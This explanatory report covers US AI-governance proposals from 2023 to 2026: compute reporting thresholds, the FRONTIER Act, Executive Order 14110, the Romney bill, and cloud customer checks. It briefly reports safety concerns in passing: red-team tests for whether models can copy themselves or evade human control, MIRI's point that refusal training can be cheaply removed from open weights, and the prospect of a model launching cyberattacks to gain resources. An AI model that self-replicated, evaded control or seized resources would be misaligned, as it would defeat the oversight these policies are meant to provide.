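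King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks. He liked the verifiers because they can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas Congress would have to amend technical standards written into the law. But each verifier works for the company it judges, which could compromise its independence. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report on the verifiers' independence by Congress's auditors. The standard is also fairly forgiving. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

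Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could then order a suspension of 45 days on a preliminary finding, and another 90 days on a full one. Any further extension would require a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and the company could challenge the order in court.

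The FRONTIER Act would bar any other federal official from restricting a model on the same grounds. That clause would have mattered in June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos AI (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even with the Act in force, a president could still try to impose such controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from a foreign buyer.

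The bill handles its threshold worse than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. A new Commerce official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and account for better algorithms, but could only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

States couldn't fill that gap with their own new rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, because the bill would block them. Its sponsors aimed that clause at laws like those in California and New York. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules.

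The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a cosponsor, had pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing AI systems. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

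### Other proposals of 2026

Most of the other 2026 proposals give compute a smaller role. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

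A House bill from July would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte to write the federal AI standards center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the center a firmer legal basis but would not require any company to cooperate with it.

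Electricity prices led the House to pass a data center bill on September 16. It would require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. The bill does not address AI training.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. The Senate Commerce Committee, which has had the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since September 2025, will then get a Democratic chair. In October the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

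Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu of California had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair but could help more than before, because Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, with the same caveat about Trump. A hearing and a committee vote on the testing bill now look quite likely, but a law before 2029 looks much less likely.

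## The federal reporting rule for large training runs, 2023 to 2025

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act both take their threshold of 10^26 operations from an order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Congress has never required developers to report their training runs, but the executive branch did for almost 15 months under a 1950 law about military production, until President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

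### What companies had to report

The compute provisions of Executive Order 14110 fill about one of its 36 pages. They concern "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Because it is hard to tell whether a model will be that dangerous before it is built, the order used compute to identify these models until the Commerce Secretary could set other criteria.

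*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required a company above the threshold to report its current and planned training, how it protected that work from attackers, and who owned and held the model's weights. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. These included tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

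| What a company had to report | Threshold | Rough equivalent in H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | More than 10^26 operations | 29,000 chips for 100 days |
| A training run mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | 29 chips for 100 days |
| A computing cluster in one data center | 10^20 operations per second at peak speed | 100,000 chips |

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26, and four ordinary eight-chip servers could reach it in about three months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computing for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, on the optimistic assumption that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At the same rate, a 10^23 run would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

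The cluster threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it would take about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, and they would draw about 128 megawatts, excluding cooling. It would take about 320,000 of the older A100s, which peak at 312 trillion operations per second. The order didn't specify the number format, though, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough if those operations were counted.

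A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 run in about 29 days. But a developer with 29,000 of them could finish the same run in 100 days without having to report the cluster. Officials therefore couldn't have relied on cluster reports to identify a developer who did not report a training run.

### The quarterly rule

The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over private companies so that American industry can supply the military. It also lets the government demand information, including for studies of what industry can produce. The Commerce Department relied on this power for the reporting duty. (The order's provisions on foreign customers of American cloud companies rested on a different emergency law.)

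BIS, the department's export-control bureau, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed replacing this one-time survey with regular reports. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to email BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

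A developer that planned to start a run on September 1 would have had to report it by April 15, four and a half months ahead. But if it decided on April 16 to start a run on April 20, its next notice wouldn't have been due until July 15, when a 100-day run would have been nearly over. Such late notice would probably have been rare, because companies plan runs of this size long in advance.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

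To justify using a defense law, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software would need to build these models into their products. The government, it said, therefore had to know whether the models were available, reliable and safe from hackers. This argument explains less well the questions about whether a model can copy itself or help a terrorist, which have little to do with what American industry can produce. For those, BIS argued that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who use such models.

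Neither the order's reporting provisions nor the proposed rule would have let BIS block a model, however badly it did in testing.

### The fight over a wartime law

Republicans in Congress objected well before BIS published its proposal. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent. She complained that he had used emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), published the day BIS sent its survey, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Rounds had himself been drafting AI laws with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

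The fullest debate took place on March 21, 2024, in a House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace of South Carolina. "What does this have to do with defense production?" Mace asked, according to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She called the executive order an overreach and "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the Defense Production Act was for wars and temporary emergencies, and that the new powers would have no natural end because AI isn't going away.

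Attorneys general from 20 states had already made a similar argument in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Utah Attorney General, they wrote that the act lets a president order the production of materials for defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

The administration had a decent case for using the Defense Production Act to conduct a survey. The act explicitly allows the government to require reports and study the capabilities of industry, and critics focused on its powers over production. But a permanent quarterly duty to report safety tests is harder to describe as an industry study.

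Mace also said developers had to notify the government "if they are even considering developing new AI systems", which was an exaggeration because nearly every developer fell below the thresholds. Her warning that a government file on the most valuable AI projects would attract foreign hackers was more reasonable. The act restricts what officials may disclose, but that doesn't prevent hackers from stealing the information.

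Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order, saying it balanced innovation with equity. He quoted an earlier witness who had said, "Brakes help you drive faster." He spent little time on the legal question.

Several critics said the decision belonged to Congress. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, Tim Burchett of Tennessee asked whether Congress would be better suited to regulate AI, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed. In her testimony for the Cato Institute, Jennifer Huddleston accepted that Congress might create a similar requirement, but said an executive order under this act went far beyond the act's usual purpose.

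But few of these critics wanted Congress to pass the same rule. Mace praised Congress for moving cautiously, and Thierer wanted a law that overrode state rules and let developers proceed. A statute would have resolved their objection to Biden's authority, but they also objected to regulating developers at all.

### Revocation and a voluntary replacement

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had cited Biden's order as part of its authority for the proposed quarterly reporting rule. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal. Trump could end the reporting duty without Congress's consent because Congress had never written it into law.

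The new administration could still use the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, after reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use it against Anthropic, two Democratic senators made an argument much like Mace's. Elizabeth Warren said Congress hadn't passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

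Trump signed his own order on advanced models on June 2, 2026. It seeks government access to them before release, but participation is voluntary and the order explicitly rules out licensing or advance approval. An earlier outline would have given officials 90 days with each model, and the final order gives them less, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Biden's order only required companies to report on their models. Under Trump's order, officials may be able to examine the model itself if a company cooperates, but they may learn nothing about a company that declines.

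### Does compute measure danger?

Some critics thought 10^26 was the wrong test regardless of who imposed it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that no government had explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, no model in use reached the American threshold, although existing models were already causing harm.

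Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare models by size, while the threshold counts operations. A developer can train a small model on so much data that it takes nearly as much compute as a larger one, or more. Still, the examples show that developers were learning to get better performance from a model of a given size.

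She suggested a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The adjusting threshold would keep the rule current. But it would cover some models even in a year when none was dangerous, and developers might not know whether their models were covered until they saw what others had released.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, replied to Hooker. They agreed that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute usually improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually bring more abilities, and more abilities usually bring more danger, but none of these relationships is exact. However, they thought Hooker had misunderstood the threshold's purpose. They wanted it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study. The precautions for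 each model should then be based on tests of the model itself. American environmental officials similarly check whether pollution exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full assessment.

Their best argument was that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet or count its users before release. Hooker's index would have the same problem to the extent that it depends on how well a finished model performs.

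Treating the compute threshold as a filter is a good defense against the charge that it catches harmless models. Under Biden's order, the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to file some paperwork. The defense is much weaker if dangerous models fall below the threshold, because the filter misses them. Whether compute thresholds still make sense therefore depends mostly on how many dangerous models they miss, and changes in how developers build and run AI have made that problem worse.

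### Cheaper training and heavier use

Developers now put much more work into a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, since later training usually added about 1% to the total. Then developers began rewarding models for working through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The added training probably took less than 10% as much compute as the original pre-training, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

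Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. From 10% of pre-training compute, it would take one more tenfold increase for the two to be equal. If a company then spent 7 × 10^25 operations on each, only the pre-training would count under Heim and Koessler's method, and the model would fall below the 10^26 reporting threshold. BIS's proposed rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, so both would count, and the company would have to report the model because the total would be 1.4 × 10^26.

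But even BIS's definition would miss much of the compute used to produce a distilled model, a small "student" trained to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute. Governments typically count only the student's training. Under Biden's order, a company that trained a teacher with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report it, but could then have released a much smaller and nearly as capable student without reporting the student.

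Developers can also make up for less training with more inference, the computation a finished model does each time someone uses it. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. A developer with 290 H100-class chips could finish that smaller run in 100 days. The hundredfold saving is an illustration and may not apply to every task. The extra inference also makes answers slower and more expensive, which matters much less to someone who needs help with one attack than to a company with millions of customers.

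More models cross any fixed compute threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to keep that number manageable will cause officials to miss more of the small but capable models, while lowering it will give them even more reports to read.

The critics have been right about a good deal since 2024, but they haven't found another test that works before training begins. *Beyond Training* still supports using thresholds to pick out models to examine, but not as a substitute for rules on what happens after training. Epoch AI suggests adding tests of what models can do, or regulating companies instead of individual models. The FRONTIER Act partly takes the second approach by basing its heaviest duties on revenue and spending.

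The duty to report computing clusters is the part of Biden's order that would be most effective today. Heim and Koessler point out that it depended only on possessing the machines. It would have applied to a data center used only for reasoning training or inference. As Biden signed it, the duty covered only chips in a single data center, so a company could have avoided it by spreading its chips over several sites. BIS's proposal would have counted all machines joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second, wherever they were.

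## The Romney proposals and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Congress could have preserved the reporting rule in Biden's executive order by writing it into law. In April 2024, nine months before Trump revoked the order, four senators proposed a permanent system that would have required licenses as well as reporting. The four were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. They justified the proposal almost entirely on national security grounds. In December they introduced a version with fewer requirements as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which expired about two weeks later.

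### The framework of April 2024

The senators set out their plan in a letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues working on AI legislation (U.S. Senate, 2024). The letter concerns the "extreme risks" that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators left bias, fraud and lost jobs to other bills.

They conceded that a determined person, especially an expert, could already find much of the dangerous information online. But they worried about a single tool that gathers it all and explains it to anyone who asks simple questions. They cited a study in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb. Its first answers contained widely available information, but follow-up questions produced more precise estimates.

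The framework would impose duties at each stage of a model's life. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report large purchases or heavy use and check who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the government before starting a training run above 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft.

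The developer would need a license before releasing the model. The licenses would come in tiers, so anyone could download a low-risk model, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

Requiring reports from both sellers and developers would have let officials check one against the other. If a cloud company reported that a customer had used 29,000 chips for 100 days, and no developer had given notice of a training run, officials would have known which customer to question. Biden's order provided a weaker check because it asked cloud companies to report only foreign customers' training runs. The framework had no equivalent of Shavit's inspections, so a company that owned its chips and lied about their use might have escaped notice.

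The senators offered four options for who would enforce the rules. The first was a committee of several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The second was the Commerce Department, which could use its export-control bureau and its standards institute. The third was the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified work. The fourth was a new agency.

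### Early reactions

Schumer's group published its own road map for AI legislation in May. The road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), and the road map left the usual committees to draft the laws. Romney said in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

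IBM opposed licensing and federal oversight of advanced models. It wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. It also favored publishing models openly, arguing that a large community of outside developers will find dangers that a single company misses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, disagreed with IBM about open models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. MIRI (2024) therefore wanted officials to judge an open model as if it had no such training. The outside developers IBM mentioned might well find the danger, but they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

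MIRI welcomed the framework but thought it covered only half the problem, because all four risks involve a person misusing a model. A model could also do serious damage on its own, for example by launching a cyberattack to get more resources, even if its users meant well. Since that could happen during training or internal use, MIRI wanted tests from the training stage onward, with outside auditors. Some of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened at that stage.

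MIRI also expected that the threshold would need to be lowered, because the compute required for a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in May 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 in January 2027.

### The bill of December 2024

The four senators introduced their bill on December 19, 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would run it. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules and would borrow others from agencies such as the National Security Agency. The bill authorized $50 million, though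 Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

Moran said the sponsors had received feedback from the tech industry, government and others, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. He didn't say who had asked for which changes, but the bill was much lighter than the framework:

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
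|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and cloud companies | Report large purchases or use; vet customers | Identify foreign customers; report risky ones |
| Before a training run | Developer notifies the government | No notice |
| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer submits test results; the office may forbid release |
| Limits on how widely to share a model | Tiers of license | None |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |

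With the notice before training and the reports on large purchases both gone, officials also lost their cross-check.

The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, could be used by people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking. A Chinese company offering such a model to Americans would have had the same duties as OpenAI. But a model still in training has no users, so a developer could have argued that it wasn't covered yet. Officials could only recommend a new definition to Congress, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025.

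A company that fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large open model to summarize medical notes would have had to meet the government's security standards, run the required weapons tests and give notice before selling the product. The sponsors also wrote in the bill that new requirements should not keep out new companies, and they may not have noticed the conflict.

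### How the office could stop a release

The office would have had a year to design what the sponsors called a "take-home test", which developers would have run themselves before sending in the results. The test would have measured how much a model adds to the "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do toward building a weapon without a covered model.

That baseline would have risen as small models improved, because it excludes help from covered models but not from smaller ones. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could guide a beginner through most of the steps to a nerve agent, a larger model that gave the same help would add little and might pass.

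After accepting a developer's notice, the office could start a review and would have to finish it within 90 days. It could then forbid the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the weapons or cyber risks. The office would have to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

Hassan's office described this as a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't use that phrase, but it would largely have that effect, because a developer could release any model that the review office hadn't forbidden. Under the April licensing plan, a developer couldn't have released a model until the government approved it.

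Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, an amount the maximum fine would have exceeded after about 70 days.

But the office could begin a review only after a developer gave notice. A company that released its model without notifying the office would have broken the law and risked fines and a court order. It would not have risked prison, since the office would have had no chance to forbid the release.

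FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, but no clause expressly required them to wait for the result. The Commerce Secretary could probably have fixed this by regulation. Without such a rule, a developer could have given notice and published the weights the next day, and a later prohibition would not have recovered them.

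### Who would report the 29,000-chip run

Suppose an American developer buys 29,000 H100-class chips, installs them in its own Texas data center and trains a model on them for 100 days. With the bill in force and the office's rules complete, these would be the reports:

| Who | What it reports about the run | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as seller | Nothing, because the buyer is American | Never |
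| Developer, as data center owner | The site's location and owner, if the cluster is large enough | Set by regulation |
| Developer | How it follows the safety-testing and security standards | Set by regulation |
| Developer | Its test results and notice that it wants to release the model | After training, before release |

Whether the cluster meets the bill's reporting threshold depends on how officials measure its speed. The bill used the same threshold as Biden's order, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second at one site, but "theoretical maximum" could mean any of three speeds. At 10^15 operations per second each on 16-bit numbers, 29,000 chips reach 2.9 × 10^19. On 8-bit numbers they reach 5.8 × 10^19, still below the threshold. Nvidia also advertises twice the 8-bit speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. At that speed the cluster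 reaches about 1.2 × 10^20, and the developer would have to report it.

Suppose the developer spends a month on the government's test, and the office accepts its notice on day 130, counting from the start of training. The office then has until day 220 to complete a review and until day 225 to forbid the release. If the developer asks for a second review that day, the answer could come as late as day 320.

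Officials might therefore have first learned of the run more than four months after it began, unless the developer's reports on standards had mentioned it earlier. Under the quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, they would usually have known before it started. But the bill would have let them block models, a power that neither that rule nor Biden's order contained.

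The customer checks also had a gap, because they applied only to foreign customers and the bill treated any company organized under American law as American. A Chinese company could have bought the same 29,000 chips through a Delaware subsidiary, and the bill would not have required Nvidia to ask who owned the subsidiary.

### The title and the duties

The word "dominance" appears only in the bill's title. The findings are about terrorists and hostile governments that might use advanced AI to cause widespread harm. A separate "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, calls for the American industry to keep "an advantage over foreign adversaries".

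Romney's wording also changed. In April he warned of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed. In December he used nearly the same sentence but left out the reference to humanity.

Most of the duties would have fallen on American companies, because they ran most of the world's leading AI laboratories and the Commerce Department would have struggled to fine a company in Hangzhou that posted its model's weights online. Even the customer checks, the only duty aimed specifically at foreigners, would have fallen on American sellers. The bill did not restrict chip exports.

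Still, the duties follow reasonably well from the findings. If the fear is that terrorists will use an American model to build a weapon, the government has to regulate the American company that makes the model. The security standards would also have helped the United States keep its lead by making it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. How a power to stop American releases preserves American dominance is much less clear, since the office could have kept an American model off the market while a Chinese rival with similar abilities stayed available for download.

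The security case also meant that the office could require tests only for the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The sponsors thus kept the restriction that MIRI had objected to in May. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, described the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". This overstated its coverage of misalignment, since the office could have addressed a model with goals of its own only if the model posed one of the listed risks.

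### The end of the bill

The group's president, Brad Carson, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, which also campaigned for AI safety laws, said the bill bought "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation" in the group's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). A company racing a competitor to release a model would probably not consider a three-month review a minor burden. Both groups already wanted this kind of law, so their praise is weak evidence that the new title had won anyone over.

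Green-Lowe also admitted that the bill came too late to pass. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on December 19, and that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the bill as defunct.

The bill had only fifteen days, over Christmas, before that Congress ended, which is too little time to show whether national-security language could have helped it pass. Events before and after offer a little more evidence. Between April and December, the sponsors dropped licenses and the notice before training, and gained one cosponsor, a Democrat. Romney's four cosponsors were still in the Senate when the new Congress began, with two full years ahead of them, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill.

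Romney's retirement may explain part of that, since he had led the effort. He had hoped the bill would start a discussion with the incoming administration, but he was one of Trump's best-known Republican critics. On its first day, that administration revoked the order the senators had taken their threshold from.

The draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September 2026 again included the power to refuse a release. They were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to demand proof that AI companies are taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike Romney's bill, the draft that Stan described would override state AI laws.

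## Cloud computing: from customer checks to the Remote Access Security Act

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In 2023 two researchers proposed that these companies identify every customer, American or foreign, who rents enough compute to train one of the most advanced models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers only. Two years later the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict how foreigners use American chips over the internet. The act would impose no new duties on American developers who rent the same chips.

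### Know-your-customer checks for AI

Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that cloud companies should do the same for their very largest AI customers. A cloud company would use its bills to work out how many FLOP each customer had used. Before a customer reached a set threshold, the company would have to confirm the customer's registration and directors, identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it, and ask what the compute was for.

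They suggested that the checks start at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models in 2023 had been trained with that much. The cloud company would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for instance because their funding was unclear or they had strong links to a country of concern. Another warning sign was a request for far more compute than leading models normally needed, though an ambitious American start-up could also make such a request.

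Egan and Heim wanted to stop companies linked to China's military from renting chips they couldn't legally buy. They also wanted the US government to learn which American developers were building the most powerful models. If the government made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, a cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that hadn't met them.

They opposed a House bill of July 2023 that would have banned Chinese customers from using controlled chips through the cloud. The US permanently loses control of a chip shipped to China, whereas a cloud company can limit a customer's compute and cut it off at any time. A ban might also push Chinese customers toward foreign cloud companies or Chinese chips. The first argument is weaker once a customer has finished training a model, because cutting off the compute doesn't recover the model.

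### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. Besides identifying customers, they would help protect models from theft, keep records of compute use, check what developers told the government, and cut off those who broke the rules. A company could, for example, refuse to supply the chips for a large training run until the developer showed that it had notified officials. Biden's executive order relied on American developers' own reports, so cloud companies would have given the government a second source of information.

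How well it would work depends on what the companies know. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and read the privacy policies of others:

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
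| How hard each chip is working | Some companies do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | Usually not, by design | It is already hidden |

Suppose a customer rents 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days. The bill shows about 70 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The cloud company therefore knows that the customer could have crossed a threshold of 10^26 operations, but not whether it did. If the company also measures how much of their peak speed the chips used, it can lower its estimate to the true figure, about 10^26.

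That still doesn't reveal whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or ran a chatbot. Large training runs do have a recognizable pattern, since they keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside internet. In experiments, software has sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that such results might not carry over to the largest training runs in commercial data centers. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high. It would mean 50 mistakes in 1,000 large jobs, some of which could put an innocent customer under investigation.

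Without access to the code and data, a cloud company also can't tell whether a customer is training on virus genomes or has run the safety tests it promised. Heim and colleagues hoped that secure hardware would eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

Customers could also split up their work, as some people split up their transactions when banks had to report those above $10,000. A developer could train a model for 50 days with one cloud company, then move it half-trained to another, so that each company would see only half of the run. The companies could compare records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors share, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance.

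The harder problem is that several leading developers own their data centers or belong to companies that do, so a company like Google would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues wanted companies to treat their internal use like any other customer's, but a company reporting on its own research does not provide the independent check that makes the idea attractive.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

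The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined two presidents' orders and set out how both would work. On his last full day in office, in January 2021, Trump told the department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers, launching attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement that the companies report foreigners who trained large AI models.

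American cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet address. They would also have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign owners, by methods they chose, and keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Foreign firms reselling American cloud services would have had the same duties. The department could also have barred a foreign hacker, or customers from a country that hosted many foreign hackers, from opening accounts.

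If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking, the cloud company would have had to report the training run and the customer's identity. The department left the technical definition of such a model, including any compute threshold, for later.

The proposal covered only foreigners because both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats from abroad, and because Trump's order specifically concerned foreign users. Identity checks on Americans would probably have needed a different law.

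A Canadian student renting one small server would therefore have had to go through an identity check, while an American company training the world's largest model would not have. Egan and Heim had instead wanted checks on the few biggest customers, regardless of nationality.

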